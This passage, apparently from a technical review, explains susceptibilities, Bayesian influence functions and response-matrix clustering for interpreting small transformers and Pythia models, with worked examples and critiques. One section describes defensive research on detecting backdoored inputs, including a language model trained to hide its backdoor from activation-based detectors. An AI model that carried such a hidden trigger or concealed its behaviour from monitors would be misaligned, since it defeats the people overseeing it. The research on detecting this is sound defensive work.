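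The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures, also produced a similar final ranking. The quadratic formula predicts this if most of the curvatures are below 1/s, because the estimate is then proportional to the trace. But the trace was noisier during training, and in layer 1 it did not cleanly separate the induction heads from the multigram heads. Wang and colleagues judged their trace results on code inconclusive.

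To see whether the main patterns depended on chance, they trained the same architecture three more times from different random starting weights. The clusters from the first run sorted most of the heads in the new runs correctly, with exceptions such as a previous-token head that landed in the current-token cluster in one run. Some runs lacked the third stage, in which the coefficient of the whole model falls, but the coefficients of the multigram heads began to decline after the second stage in every run. Two of the four runs developed a pair of induction heads, and the other two developed only one. The association between head type and curve shape therefore seems stable for this architecture, but having one induction head for code and another for everything else can't be a general feature of it.

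## Susceptibilities: how the posterior responds to a shift in the data

A coefficient restricted to code is hard to interpret when the checkpoint is not a minimum of the loss on code alone. A susceptibility avoids this problem by keeping the training loss and measuring how the localized posterior would change if the training data contained slightly more code. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced susceptibilities as a tool for interpreting neural networks and tried them on the two-layer transformer described above.

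### The definition

As before, q is the training distribution and q' the probe distribution, with losses L and L'. For a small number h, mix the two distributions:

q_h = (1 − h) · q + h · q'

If q' is code and h is 0.01, code replaces one percent of the training text. The loss on the mixture is L_h = L + h · (L' − L), and the posterior over weights becomes

p_h(w) ∝ exp( −τ · L_h(w) ) · φ(w)

Here τ is again the inverse temperature nβ, and φ(w) is the factor that pulls the weights towards the checkpoint.

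An observable f(w) is any number computed from the weights, such as the loss on a benchmark. Write ⟨f⟩_h for its average under p_h, and ⟨f⟩ for its average when h = 0. The susceptibility of f to the shift towards q' is

χ = (1/τ) · d⟨f⟩_h / dh, taken at h = 0

So a shift of size h changes the average of f by about h · τ · χ. If χ is positive, the average rises when the data contain more of q'.

The size of χ depends on how far q' is from q. If we replace q' with an equal mixture of q and q', the difference in losses halves, and so does χ. So Baker and colleagues advise against reading much into the relative sizes of susceptibilities for different probe distributions.

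### Why no retraining is needed

The definition seems to require samples from a new posterior for every probe distribution, but a short calculation removes the need for them. The average ⟨f⟩_h is a ratio N(h)/Z(h), where

N(h) = ∫ f(w) · exp(−τL_h(w)) · φ(w) dw and Z(h) = ∫ exp(−τL_h(w)) · φ(w) dw

Only the exponential depends on h. Since L_h changes at the rate L' − L, differentiating the exponential multiplies it by −τ(L' − L). At h = 0 this gives

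N'/Z = −τ · ⟨f · (L' − L)⟩ and Z'/Z = −τ · ⟨L' − L⟩

The quotient rule says that the derivative of N/Z is N'/Z − (N/Z) · (Z'/Z). Hence

d⟨f⟩_h / dh = −τ · [ ⟨f · (L' − L)⟩ − ⟨f⟩ · ⟨L' − L⟩ ]

The bracket is the covariance of f and L' − L, which is positive when the two tend to be above their averages at the same weights. Dividing by τ gives

χ = −Cov[ f, L' − L ]

The right-hand side depends only on the original posterior, so a researcher can sample weights once, record the observable and the losses at each sample, and compute the response to any number of probe distributions. Physicists call this result the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, by which a system's spontaneous fluctuations determine how it responds to a small push.

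Elliott and Murfet illustrate the theorem with a simulated magnet, a 20-by-20 grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbors. A wall with one gap splits the grid into two halves. They measured how one spin in the left half covaries with the total spin of each half. At an inverse temperature of about 0.35, the covariance with the left half was more than 25 times the covariance with the right half, so one could detect the wall from the fluctuations alone. Near 0.44, where the spins become ordered over long distances, the ratio fell towards 1 and the covariances no longer revealed the wall. A susceptibility depends on the temperature at which it is measured, as a learning coefficient estimate does.

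For the two-layer transformer, Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 and drew 200 samples in each of four SGLD runs. They replaced L' with the loss on a mixture containing 10 percent probe data, which multiplies the susceptibility by 0.1. Each component needs its own sampling runs, and the computation for all 384 attention heads of Pythia-1.4B at a single checkpoint cost about $5,000.

The covariance identity is exact for the posterior, but it says nothing about a network that someone actually trains again on the shifted data.

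### A case worked by hand

In an example with one weight w, the training loss is L = w²/2 and the probe loss is L' = μ'(w − a)²/2, which has its minimum at w = a and curvature μ'. The observable is the excess training loss, f = w²/2. With the pull set to zero, the posterior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/τ.

The difference between the losses is

L' − L = (μ' − 1) · w²/2 − μ'a · w + a constant

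The constant has no covariance with anything. The term in w has no covariance with w², because positive and negative values of w cancel. That leaves the covariance of w²/2 with itself, which is a quarter of the variance of w², or 1/(2τ²). Therefore

χ = (1 − μ') / (2τ²)

For μ' = 4 and τ = 100, this is −0.00015. It doesn't depend on the displacement a, even though a determines which weight best fits the probe data.

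One can check the result without the identity. On the mixture, the curvature is 1 + 3h and the minimum lies at 4ah/(1 + 3h). The average of w²/2 is 1/(2τ(1 + 3h)) plus half the squared position of the minimum. At h = 0, the first term changes at a rate of −3/(2τ) = −0.015, and the second at a rate of zero because it grows like h². Dividing the total by τ gives −0.00015 again.

The displacement does matter for shifts of finite size. With a = 1, the squared position adds about 8h² to the average of w²/2, which exceeds the drop of 0.015h once h is above about 0.002. Above that value, the susceptibility in this example has the wrong sign. When probe data make up one percent of the mixture, the average rises from 0.0050 to 0.0056, although the susceptibility is negative.

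### Is it the rate of change of the learning coefficient?

The estimate λ̂ from the first section is τ times the posterior average of the excess loss. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of the susceptibility of the excess loss as "a kind of 'rate of change'" of the learning coefficient. The worked case shows that this can't be literally true. For every small h, the loss on the mixture is quadratic in one weight, so the true learning coefficient at the loss's minimum stays at 1/2. Its rate of change is therefore zero, but χ is −0.00015.

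The two differ because changing the data affects the estimate in two places. The estimate on the mixture is λ̂_h = τ · ⟨L_h − L_h(w*)⟩_h, where h enters through the loss as well as through the posterior. The product rule gives

dλ̂_h / dh = τ · ⟨ (L' − L)(w) − (L' − L)(w*) ⟩ + τ² · χ

The susceptibility measures only the effect of the change in the posterior, with the loss being averaged held fixed. In the worked case, the last term is 10,000 × (−0.00015) = −1.5. It exactly cancels the other term, which is +1.5 because the probe loss rises faster than the training loss as w moves away from 0. The new data narrow the posterior, which lowers the average of the old loss, but they also steepen the loss by the same factor.

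A pull towards the checkpoint makes the cancellation incomplete, so the estimate λ̂ can move in the opposite direction to the susceptibility χ. In the same example with nβ = 30 and γ = 300, λ̂ rises by 0.12 per unit of h, while χ is negative. A negative susceptibility therefore shows that the average excess loss on the old data would fall, but not that the model or one of its components would become simpler.

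### One token at a time

Write ℓ_(x,y)(w) for the loss on predicting the next token y after the context x. The per-token susceptibility of this prediction is

χ_(x,y) = −Cov[ f, ℓ_(x,y) − L ]

The covariance of f with an average is the average of the covariances. If we draw the pairs (x, y) from q', the average of ℓ_(x,y) − L is L' − L, so the average of χ_(x,y) is

−Cov[ f, L' − L ] = χ

This holds for any q'. A researcher who has per-token values for a broad sample of text can get the susceptibility for legal text or code by averaging over the legal or code tokens. The per-token values also show when a few tokens produce the total. For example, if 90 percent of the tokens in a dataset have a value of −0.2 and the rest have +3, the dataset's susceptibility is +0.12.

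The per-token values average to zero over the training distribution, because choosing q' = q produces no shift. A value of zero therefore marks a typical token, which may still be connected with the observable.

Baker and colleagues found that the per-token values accounted for much of the variation between datasets, and that the same token could have a positive value in one context and a negative value in another. The values correlated very little with the token's loss or with the change in its loss after ablation. Susceptibilities therefore contain information that these older measurements don't, though the low correlation alone can't show that this information is about how the model works.

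### Components, and what the signs mean

To study a single attention head, Baker and colleagues chose an observable that measures the excess loss due to that head alone. As before, v stands for the weights of the component and u for all the others. The component observable is

f_C(w) = δ(u − u*) · [ L(w) − L(w*) ]

The Dirac delta δ restricts an average to the weights with u = u*. The average of f_C multiplied by τ is the weight-restricted estimate of the learning coefficient, apart from a factor for how probable u* is under the full posterior. This factor is the same for every probe distribution, so Baker and colleagues leave it out.

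Baker and colleagues subtract the component's mean over all tokens in the sample from each per-token value, then call negative values *expression* and positive values *suppression*. A token's value is negative when changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on that token, as one would expect if the head helps to predict it. The value is positive when changes that raise the overall loss tend to make the token more probable, as if the head had been making it less probable. In a text that repeats the phrase "Prior Art", for instance, several heads had higher values on the repeated phrase, which the researchers interpret as suppression of the induction pattern.

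The formula supports this reading less firmly than the names suggest, because a susceptibility of zero represents the average token. In the worked case with μ' = 0.5, the susceptibility is +0.000025, but the probe loss still rises, only more gently, when w moves away from a = 0, so the weight is not working against the probe data. A positive value can mean that a component opposes a prediction, or only that it supports the prediction less than it supports the average one.

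The other difficulty is that the delta makes the response depend on weights outside the component. The average of f_C comes from samples in which only v varies, but the average of ℓ_(x,y) − L comes from samples in which every weight varies. Suppose the training loss is (u² + v²)/2 and the loss on some token is 2u² + v². Changing v raises the loss on this token twice as fast as on the average token, so the component v supports the prediction. If only v varied in both averages, the susceptibility would be −1/(2τ²), which indicates expression. The definition with the delta adds 3/(4τ²), for a total of +1/(4τ²), which indicates suppression. The extra term arises because more data of this kind would hold u closer to u*, and the delta counts only samples at u = u*.

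For a given token, the average over the full posterior is the same for all heads. It enters each head's value multiplied by that head's average excess loss, so it shifts the values of all heads in the same direction. Subtracting each head's mean over tokens doesn't remove this shift, because the average differs from token to token.

In a preliminary investigation, Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between their notion of suppression and an established one that is based on the direct effect of individual neurons on the model's output scores. Expression and suppression are therefore best treated as names for the signs of susceptibilities until another kind of experiment confirms what a particular head does.

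### What each observable can detect

In the worked case, the susceptibility depended on the curvature μ' but not on the displacement a. If the observable is instead the weight itself, f = w, the susceptibility depends on both. The covariance of w with (μ' − 1)w²/2 is zero, and its covariance with −μ'a · w is −μ'a/τ, so χ = μ'a/τ. With μ' = 4, a = 1 and τ = 100, this is 0.04.

Elliott and Murfet derive the general rule by expanding the covariance for large τ. They start with a regular minimum, where the loss rises quadratically in every direction. Let μ_i be the curvature in direction i, and let ∂_i be the slope at the minimum in that direction. For two observables f and g,

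Cov[f, g] ≈ (1/τ) · Σ (∂_i f · ∂_i g) / μ_i

Flat directions contribute most to the susceptibility because the posterior spreads furthest along them. If f has a slope at the minimum, the leading term of its susceptibility depends on slopes and curvatures. The excess loss has no slope there, so this term vanishes and the next one, of order 1/τ², becomes the leading one.

With one weight, a training loss of μw²/2 + αw³/6 near the minimum, and a token whose loss has slope b and curvature μ_z there, the excess loss has the susceptibility

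χ ≈ (1/(2τ²)) · [ 1 − μ_z/μ + αb/μ² ]

The part without α is the result from the worked case. The coefficient α measures how lopsided the valley is. If α is positive, the loss rises more steeply to the right, and the average weight under the posterior lies slightly to the left of the minimum. Data that pull the weight to the right bring this average back towards the minimum and so reduce the excess loss. The displacement therefore now affects the susceptibility. With a = 1, setting α = 0.5 in the worked case changes it from −0.00015 to −0.00025.

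From this expansion, Elliott and Murfet conclude that susceptibilities of the excess loss probe the cubic and higher terms of the loss. They set aside the curvature part because it averages to zero over the training data, and they regard the structure that Baker and colleagues found as direct evidence of a nonzero cubic term. But the cubic part also averages to zero, as every per-token susceptibility must. In the worked case, the susceptibility varies with μ' even though the cubic term is zero, so differences in curvature between tokens could produce structure without a cubic term.

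The choice of observable matters even more at a singular minimum, where many weights share the lowest loss. Suppose the loss is u²/2 and doesn't depend on another weight v. The localized posterior has variance 1/(τ + γ) in u but 1/γ in v. An observable that changes with v would mostly measure drift along v, which is limited only by the pull toward the checkpoint. The excess loss is zero everywhere on the set of minimal loss, so this drift doesn't affect it. Elliott and Murfet recommend observables that are zero on this set. The loss on a single example, measured relative to the checkpoint, is zero there if all the minimal weights make the same predictions, which is guaranteed when the model can match the true distribution exactly.

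### Influence functions and the loss kernel

Statisticians have long asked a narrower version of the same question: how would a result change if one training example counted slightly more? The classical influence function answers it at the minimum itself. If the example has loss ℓ_i, and H is the Hessian of the total training loss, the minimum moves by −H⁻¹∇ℓ_i per unit of extra weight, and the observable f changes by

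−∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_i

The formula requires an invertible H, which neural networks don't have. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to every curvature.

A Bayesian influence function replaces the observable's value at the minimum with its posterior average, so the covariance identity gives the influence without the Hessian. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the loss on a query example j as the observable, so the influence of training example i is −Cov[ℓ_j, ℓ_i]. Apart from scaling and centering conventions, this is a susceptibility with a per-sample loss as its observable. They show that under a quadratic approximation, the leading term of the Bayesian influence function is the damped classical influence function, with γ as the damping constant.

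The loss kernel is the same covariance without the minus sign. It requires no distinction between training data and queries, and it measures similarity. Two inputs are similar if their losses rise and fall together as the weights fluctuate.

| Quantity | What responds | What changes in the data | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component susceptibility | Average excess training loss, with the weights outside the component held fixed | The share of a probe distribution or token | −Cov[f_C, L' − L] |
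| Classical influence function | An observable at the minimum | The weight of one training example | −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_i |
| Bayesian influence function | Average loss on one example | The weight of one training example | −Cov[ℓ_j, ℓ_i] |
| Loss kernel | Nothing, since it compares two inputs | Nothing | Cov[ℓ_z, ℓ_z'] |

### Predicting what retraining does

Data attribution is the task of identifying the training examples responsible for a model's behavior. It offers a direct test of whether posterior covariances predict what happens when a network is trained on different data. Kreer and colleagues ran this test on ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million weights, using the CIFAR-10 images. They retrained the network 100 times on random subsets of the images. For each subset, they predicted the losses on 10,000 test images by adding up the influences of the images in the subset, and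 they computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. They repeated the whole procedure five times.

Bayesian influence functions did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading method that approximates the Hessian layer by layer. They were slightly better when the pool of training images was small, and slightly worse, within the margin of error, when it was large. Both methods beat two others that need less computation. Scores varied substantially across the five repetitions, but the Bayesian and EK-FAC scores agreed within each repetition. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the score is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general fail to capture the real effect of individual examples.

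The results for a language model were worse. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M 100 times on random halves of 4,096 sequences from Wikipedia. The Bayesian method scored 0.110, its best result from a wide search over sampler settings. EK-FAC scored 0.221, and a simple comparison of gradients, which ignores curvature, scored 0.198. The standard deviations were between 0.109 and 0.125. Kreer and colleagues attribute the poor result to the sampling, which is poorly understood for language models, and they expect better settings to close the gap. Until someone shows this, there is little evidence that these covariances predict the results of retraining in language models, the setting in which Baker and colleagues use susceptibilities.

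The methods also sometimes give an influence opposite signs. According to the Bayesian method, training pictures of oranges reduce the loss on a picture of a lemon, but according to EK-FAC they increase it. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right at different resolutions, since oranges could help a model recognize fruit but hurt its ability to tell fruits apart. They have not yet tested this by varying the sampler settings.

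The Bayesian method's main practical advantage so far is speed on large models when there are few queries. With 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion weights. On the small image classifier, EK-FAC was about five times faster. Kreer and colleagues compared only speed, not prediction accuracy, on the large models because retraining them would have taken too much compute.

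### Detecting anomalous inputs

The same covariances can also show that an input has little in common with ordinary data. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested this on models with backdoors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular pattern of pixels, in which case it gives an answer an attacker chose.

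Keenan and colleagues' method needs a small set of trusted inputs. It samples weights near the checkpoint and records the loss on each trusted input and on the new input. The correct answer for the new input is unknown, so the method uses the model's own answer as the label. If the loss on the new input barely correlates with the trusted losses, the method flags the input. It uses correlation instead of covariance because anomalous inputs tend to have losses that vary a lot, which can obscure the signal.

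For image classifiers, they scored each defense on a scale where 0.5 means no effect and 1 means that the defense completely stops an attack that always worked, without reducing accuracy. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with triggers in 5 percent of the training pictures, their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defense. With triggers in only 0.1 percent of the pictures, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, so neither worked well. They set each detector's threshold to maximize its score. Someone who doesn't know what an attack looks like couldn't do this, so performance in practice would probably be lower.

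For language models, they report the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Their detector scored between 0.98 and 1.00 in all the tests, which used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Four detectors that use the model's internal activations did almost as well on a simple trigger once the model had learned it thoroughly. On a trigger that depended on whether a biography described a software engineer, the best of the four scored 0.76, compared with 0.98 for their detector. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors, the best of the four scored 0.91, compared with 1.00.

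In the simple and software-engineer tests, the triggered model always answered with the same hostile sentence, so those scores don't show whether the method detects an unusual mechanism or only an unusual output. Keenan and colleagues have some evidence on this point. In models that follow different rules for different personas, the correlations separated inputs by persona as well as by the words of the answer.

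Keenan and colleagues explain the method's success with the earlier approximation, in which flat directions dominate the covariance. A backdoor must leave normal predictions intact, so it should depend mostly on weight directions in which the loss on normal data is flat, while the network's behavior on normal inputs depends mostly on steep directions. If this separation were perfect, the leading term of the covariance between a normal and a triggered input would be zero. They acknowledge that the separation is only partial in real networks.

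The detector has to evaluate each input at many sampled weights, which takes far more compute than a single pass through the model. It also requires trusted inputs that the model handles by normal means, and correct answers alone don't guarantee this. Detection declined gradually as the share of trusted inputs containing the trigger rose to 5 percent. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a less compute-intensive, activation-based detector on every input and using this one to check the inputs it flags.

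## Reading patterns and concepts from many susceptibilities

A single susceptibility measures one response that the researcher has chosen in advance, such as how one head responds to code. To find patterns that nobody has named, researchers compute many susceptibilities, arrange them in a table and look for regularities. Baker and colleagues call this approach structural inference. They take the idea from condensed-matter physics, where a material's internal structure is whatever causes the patterns in its responses to outside forces.

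### The response matrix

The table, or response matrix, has one row for each data item and one column for each component of the network. A data item can be a whole dataset, such as legal text, or a single token y after a context x. Each entry is the component's susceptibility to more of that data.

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes such a table. It writes the entry for token i and head j as a sum of products,

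X_ij = a_i1 · b_1j + a_i2 · b_2j + …

where a_i1 is the score of token i on the first principal component and b_1j is the loading of head j on it. PCA picks the first product to capture as much of the table's variance as possible, the next to capture as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Each principal component therefore pairs a combination of tokens with a combination of heads. Tokens with extreme scores hint at a pattern in the data, and heads with large loadings hint at the part of the network that responds to it.

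Suppose two heads have the values 2.1 and 1.9 on some token. The pair (2.1, 1.9) equals 2 × (1, 1) + 0.1 × (1, −1), so the token scores high on what the heads share and low on the contrast between them. If both heads' values have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.98 over all tokens, the shared part accounts for 99 percent of the variance. The contrast accounts for only 1 percent, even though it contains everything that distinguishes the two heads.

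### Three principal components in a small transformer

Baker and colleagues built response matrices for the two-layer transformer with 16 heads. They drew 20,000 tokens from each of their probe datasets, which include thirteen subsets of the Pile, such as code, patents, court opinions, emails and mathematics problems. They rescaled each head's column to mean 0 and variance 1, then ran PCA on each layer separately.

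To interpret the results, they counted how many of the tokens with the most extreme scores followed each of six simple patterns, such as starting a word, ending a word or closing a bracket. For the induction pattern, they counted only repeated pairs whose second token follows the first at most 5 percent of the time in general, to exclude common phrases.

| Principal component | Variance in layer 0 | Variance in layer 1 | Tokens | Heads |
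|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | All heads about equally |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against induction patterns | 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7 against the rest |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, mixed with other patterns that differ by layer | Includes the bracket heads 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5 |

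The second principal component separates the induction circuit (two induction heads, two previous-token heads and the current-token head) from the other heads. These five heads have lower susceptibilities on induction patterns than the others do, which is the direction Baker and colleagues call expression. The PCA had no information about what the heads do, so recovering the circuit is a success, even though the component explains less than 2 percent of the variance in layer 0 and less than half a percent in layer 1.

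Several checks make it unlikely that this small component is noise. Redrawing the tokens ten times left the loadings nearly unchanged, although this tests only the choice of tokens, not the sampling of weights. More convincingly, the same grouping appeared in three more networks trained from different random starting weights, where the induction heads are in other positions, such as 1:0 in one network and 1:1 and 1:3 in another. If the signs of the eight loadings in layer 1 were random, the induction heads would all have one sign and the rest the opposite sign only about once in 128 tries.

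Another analysis, using susceptibilities to whole datasets at many points in training, also separated the multigram heads of layer 1 from the induction heads. The component that separated them accounted for 10.76 percent of the variance. The bracket component is less clear because it also includes head 1:4, whose role in bracket matching is uncertain.

Single rows of the matrix can be useful too. Head 0:1 responds to code much more negatively than the other heads do. Baker and colleagues compared it with head 0:0 on 163,000 tokens of code and found that about a third of the gap in negative susceptibility came from the space token, which occurred about 43,000 times. The space token's average susceptibility was −1.89 for 0:1 and −1.49 for 0:0. So head 0:1's apparent specialization for code is partly a strong response to spaces, which are common in code.

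### Why the heads look so alike

The first principal component weights all heads about equally, so its share of the variance implies that the values of two heads in the same layer correlate at about 0.95 on average in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1. Baker and colleagues interpret this component as a sign that the model has learned to group tokens into words.

The definition of the component susceptibility suggests another source. As the previous section showed, it includes an average over all the weights, which is the same for every head. A larger version of the earlier two-weight example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 16 heads each have ten weight directions, and the training loss has curvature 1 in all of them. Let μ_j be the curvature of some token's loss in the directions of head j, and let S be the sum of μ_j − 1 over all heads. With no pull towards the checkpoint, the token's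 susceptibility for head j is

χ_j = [ 25 · S − 30 · (μ_j − 1) ] / τ²

If the token depends mainly on one head, with μ = 2 for that head and 1.1 for each of the other fifteen, then S = 2.5. The susceptibility is +32.5/τ² for the main head and +59.5/τ² for each of the others. All sixteen values are positive, which would count as suppression, even though the token's loss rises faster than average whichever head changes. The sign is therefore uninformative here, but the main head can still be identified by its lower value.

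The shared term 25 · S measures how much faster than average the loss on this token rises when the whole network fluctuates. If it dominates in real networks too, then the first principal component mostly shows which predictions are fragile. This would fit the signs that Baker and colleagues report, because word endings, repeated phrases and closing brackets are often easy to predict, and noise can raise the loss most on confident predictions. This conjecture is easy to test, since the method already collects the samples needed to compute the shared term separately.

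### The missing agreement with ablation

Baker and colleagues take the near-zero correlation between per-token susceptibilities and ablation effects, mentioned earlier, as evidence that susceptibilities provide a new signal. They found this correlation in two heads, 0:0 and 1:2, on code and mathematics problems. In a sample of legal text, the susceptibilities of head 1:4 clearly marked the repeated phrases, while the ablation effects did not.

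A skeptic could call the low correlation a failed check, because if a negative susceptibility means that the head helps to predict a token, removing the head should make that token harder to predict. As noted earlier, susceptibilities also don't track the direct effects of neurons on the output scores, so neither of two independent tests supports the expression-and-suppression reading.

Much of the puzzle arises because the heads in layer 1 have nearly identical susceptibilities, while ablation affects different tokens for different heads, which is how researchers originally sorted the heads into types. The susceptibilities therefore can't match the ablation effects for every head. The comparison mostly tested the part of the susceptibilities that the heads share, and there is little reason to expect that part to agree with the effect of ablating a single head. A fairer comparison would first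 subtract each token's average over the heads from both measures.

Ablation also makes one large change, for which later layers can partly compensate, whereas a susceptibility depends on many small ones. But the susceptibility results still rely on ablation, because the main evidence that the second principal component reflects real structure is that its grouping of heads matches the types that ablation had helped to identify. So the way susceptibilities group the heads is well supported, but what they imply about a head's effect on a particular token is not yet.

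### The spacing fin

The response matrix can also show when structure appears during training. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) computed it for the same small transformer at several checkpoints, this time using the heads of both layers together, so each token had 16 values. They plotted the tokens in a plane with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighboring points together but can distort larger distances.

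The points form a long, thin shape because most of the variance lies along one direction, 98.81 percent at step 900 and 95.19 percent at the end of training. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction circuit develops, the shape thickens and the induction patterns separate from the word endings. Over the same period, the second principal component's share of the variance among induction tokens rises from 2.3 to 6.4 percent.

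The tokens for spaces and line breaks changed in a less expected way. By step 9,000, a group of them had split off from the main body, and it later reattached as a projection that Wang and colleagues call the spacing fin. The fin consists of spacing tokens that follow other spacing tokens. Tokens further out follow more of them, and some at the edge follow hundreds of spaces. The group stayed separate when the researchers changed UMAP's main setting, and the average susceptibilities, which do not depend on UMAP, also varied with the number of preceding spaces.

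Wang and colleagues suggest from this that the model has developed a way to count spaces, possibly spread over many heads. The evidence shows that the response depends on the length of the run, but that dependence doesn't require counting. A token after a long run of spaces is almost certainly another space, and the model's growing confidence in that prediction could change the susceptibilities in the same way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain the mechanism.

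They also trained three more networks with different starting weights and data order. The same kinds of tokens tended to occupy the same regions of the picture, with some differences, and the networks developed similarly overall. However, spaces probably matter partly because of the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It has a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens and often leaves spaces as separate tokens.

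### Modes as an explanation of clusters

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory of modes described earlier to explain why tokens with similar roles should have similar susceptibilities. Each mode α has a strength σ_α, a context pattern that weights every context, and a continuation pattern that weights every next token.

For a context x and a next token y, let m_αβ(x, y) be the weight of x in context pattern α times the weight of y in continuation pattern β. Gordon and colleagues call these numbers propensities. With α = β, they show how much each mode contributes to the probability of y after x:

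q(y|x) = Σ_α σ_α · m_αα(x, y)

The susceptibility of the token has a similar decomposition:

χ_(x,y) = Σ_αβ m_αβ(x, y) · χ_αβ − χ̄

Here χ_αβ is the model's response to the pair of patterns α and β, and χ̄ is a constant that makes the average over all tokens zero. Both χ_(x,y) and χ_αβ are lists with one number per component of the network. The propensities depend only on the data, and the responses depend on the model but not on the token.

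The loss on a token is one entry in a table of the model's losses on every possible token in every context. If we describe this table in terms of patterns instead of single tokens, each entry becomes a weighted sum, with the propensities as weights. A covariance with a sum is the sum of the covariances, so the susceptibility is also a weighted sum with the same weights.

This equation holds exactly for any complete set of perpendicular patterns, so the modes explain something only if a few terms dominate the sum. According to Gordon and colleagues, this requires that the context load on few context patterns, that the token load on few continuation patterns, and that the matched pairs, with α = β, outweigh the mixed ones.

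A small example from the paper shows when this works. Three equally common contexts all end in a period. One is always followed by a capitalized word, one always by a newline, and the third by either. The decomposition has two modes, an average of the two continuations and a contrast between them. The third context has zero weight on the contrast.

Suppose the ambiguous context continues with a capitalized word 80 percent of the time. The certain capitalized word then has a propensity of 1.26 on the average mode and 0.10 on the contrast, while the certain newline has 0.08 and 1.63. Each continuation has its own dominant mode, as the theory requires. If the two continuations are equally likely in the ambiguous context, both have the same matched propensities, 0.71 and 0.87. They differ only in the mixed pairs, whose values have the same size but opposite signs. Pythia-14M puts capitalized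 words and newlines after periods into separate clusters, which no single shared mode could explain in the even case.

### When nearby vectors mean the same thing

Gordon and colleagues argue that if y follows x for much the same reasons that y' follows x', the two lists of propensities are close, so the susceptibility vectors are close too. The lists can't literally be close over all modes, because in this framework the lists of any two different sequences are perpendicular, and the list for a context with probability q(x) has length 1/√q(x), which is at least 1. In the example above, each list has length √3, and the distance between the lists for the certain capitalized word and the certain newline is √6, whatever follows the ambiguous context.

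Two sequences that agree only on the strong modes have close vectors if the model responds weakly to all the modes on which they differ. Gordon and colleagues note that close vectors therefore don't necessarily mean similar data, since the model may not respond to a difference that exists in the data. For example, a model that has never learned when a period ends a paragraph might give newlines and capitalized words similar vectors, even though they follow different contexts.

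A third possibility is that the model distinguishes the two sequences but the measurement doesn't. A response matrix for Pythia-14M reduces a huge number of mode pairs to 32 numbers, one for each measured component, so many different combinations of modes must give the same vector. Sequences in a cluster have similar vectors and may share a pattern in the data, but the cluster alone doesn't prove that they do.

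### The clusters of Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibility vectors for 780,000 token sequences, 60,000 from each of thirteen Pile subsets. They rescaled each column and subtracted each token's average over the components, which removes the part the components share. That part dominated the smaller model's susceptibilities. They then linked each sequence to its 45 nearest neighbors, giving closer neighbors more weight.

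They looked for sets with low conductance in the resulting graph. A set's conductance is roughly the weight of the links that leave it divided by the total weight of its members' links, so a value near 0 means the group is well separated. Their algorithm picks a random sequence, ranks the sequences around it by how often a random walk that keeps returning to the start visits them, and takes the part of the ranking with the lowest conductance. It discards groups of fewer than 20 sequences and groups that include nearly everything within reach, removes the sequences it has processed, and starts again.

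This produced 510 non-overlapping clusters, which average 976 sequences each and together contain almost two thirds of the sample. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, wrote a label for each cluster, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In most of the 30 random clusters they examined in detail, a single theme described more than 90 percent of the sequences.

Some clusters separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks for multiplication are in different clusters from asterisks that mark italics, and parentheses that open a function call are in different clusters from those that open an answer option such as "(a)". Other clusters join different tokens with the same role. The letters h, u, y, o and w form a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign, and "will", "must", "should" and "would" form one when they follow a subject. Other clusters contain fixed phrases, such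 as "on" after "based", as the theory of modes predicts for pairs that nearly always occur together.

Clusters can also form chains. In web pages, separate clusters contain the opening angle bracket, the tag name, its attributes and the closing tag. The context of a sequence in a later cluster often includes a member of an earlier cluster, as one would expect if the later prediction depends on the earlier token.

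These clusters are good evidence that the vectors reflect a token's role as well as its identity. Gordon and colleagues also say that the two uses of the parenthesis seem to involve different computational mechanisms, but the clusters don't establish this. Two predictions can respond differently to noise in the weights because their contexts differ, even if the same heads produce both. Many of the clusters also come from the mathematics problems, which a program generated in a few fixed formats. Equal sampling gives these problems as much weight as ordinary web pages.

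### Checking the clusters against other methods

Gordon and colleagues checked their clusters against the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and many of these features have a recognizable meaning. No sparse autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so the team used ones for the larger Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features in each of three layers.

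For each cluster, Gordon and colleagues took up to 30 sequences and compared each feature's activation at the target token with its activations on the other tokens in a window of about 60. They counted a feature as active if its activation at the target token was in the top tenth of its values in the window and above 0.1. A feature matched the cluster if it was active in at least 80 percent of the sequences. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 percent) had a match. As a baseline, they measured how often each matched feature was active on sequences from 20 other random clusters, and almost all the rates were below 5 percent.

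This baseline shows that the matched features are specific, but it doesn't measure how often matches occur by chance. Judging whether 50.8 percent is impressive would require applying the same criterion to groups formed more simply, such as all sequences that share a target token and the token before it. Such groups might match well, because the features were measured at the position where the model has already read the target token. A feature that only recognizes an opening parenthesis could match a cluster of opening parentheses, even though the susceptibilities concern the prediction of that token. Gordon and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the match rate, because several features usually describe one token, while the clustering puts each token in one group.

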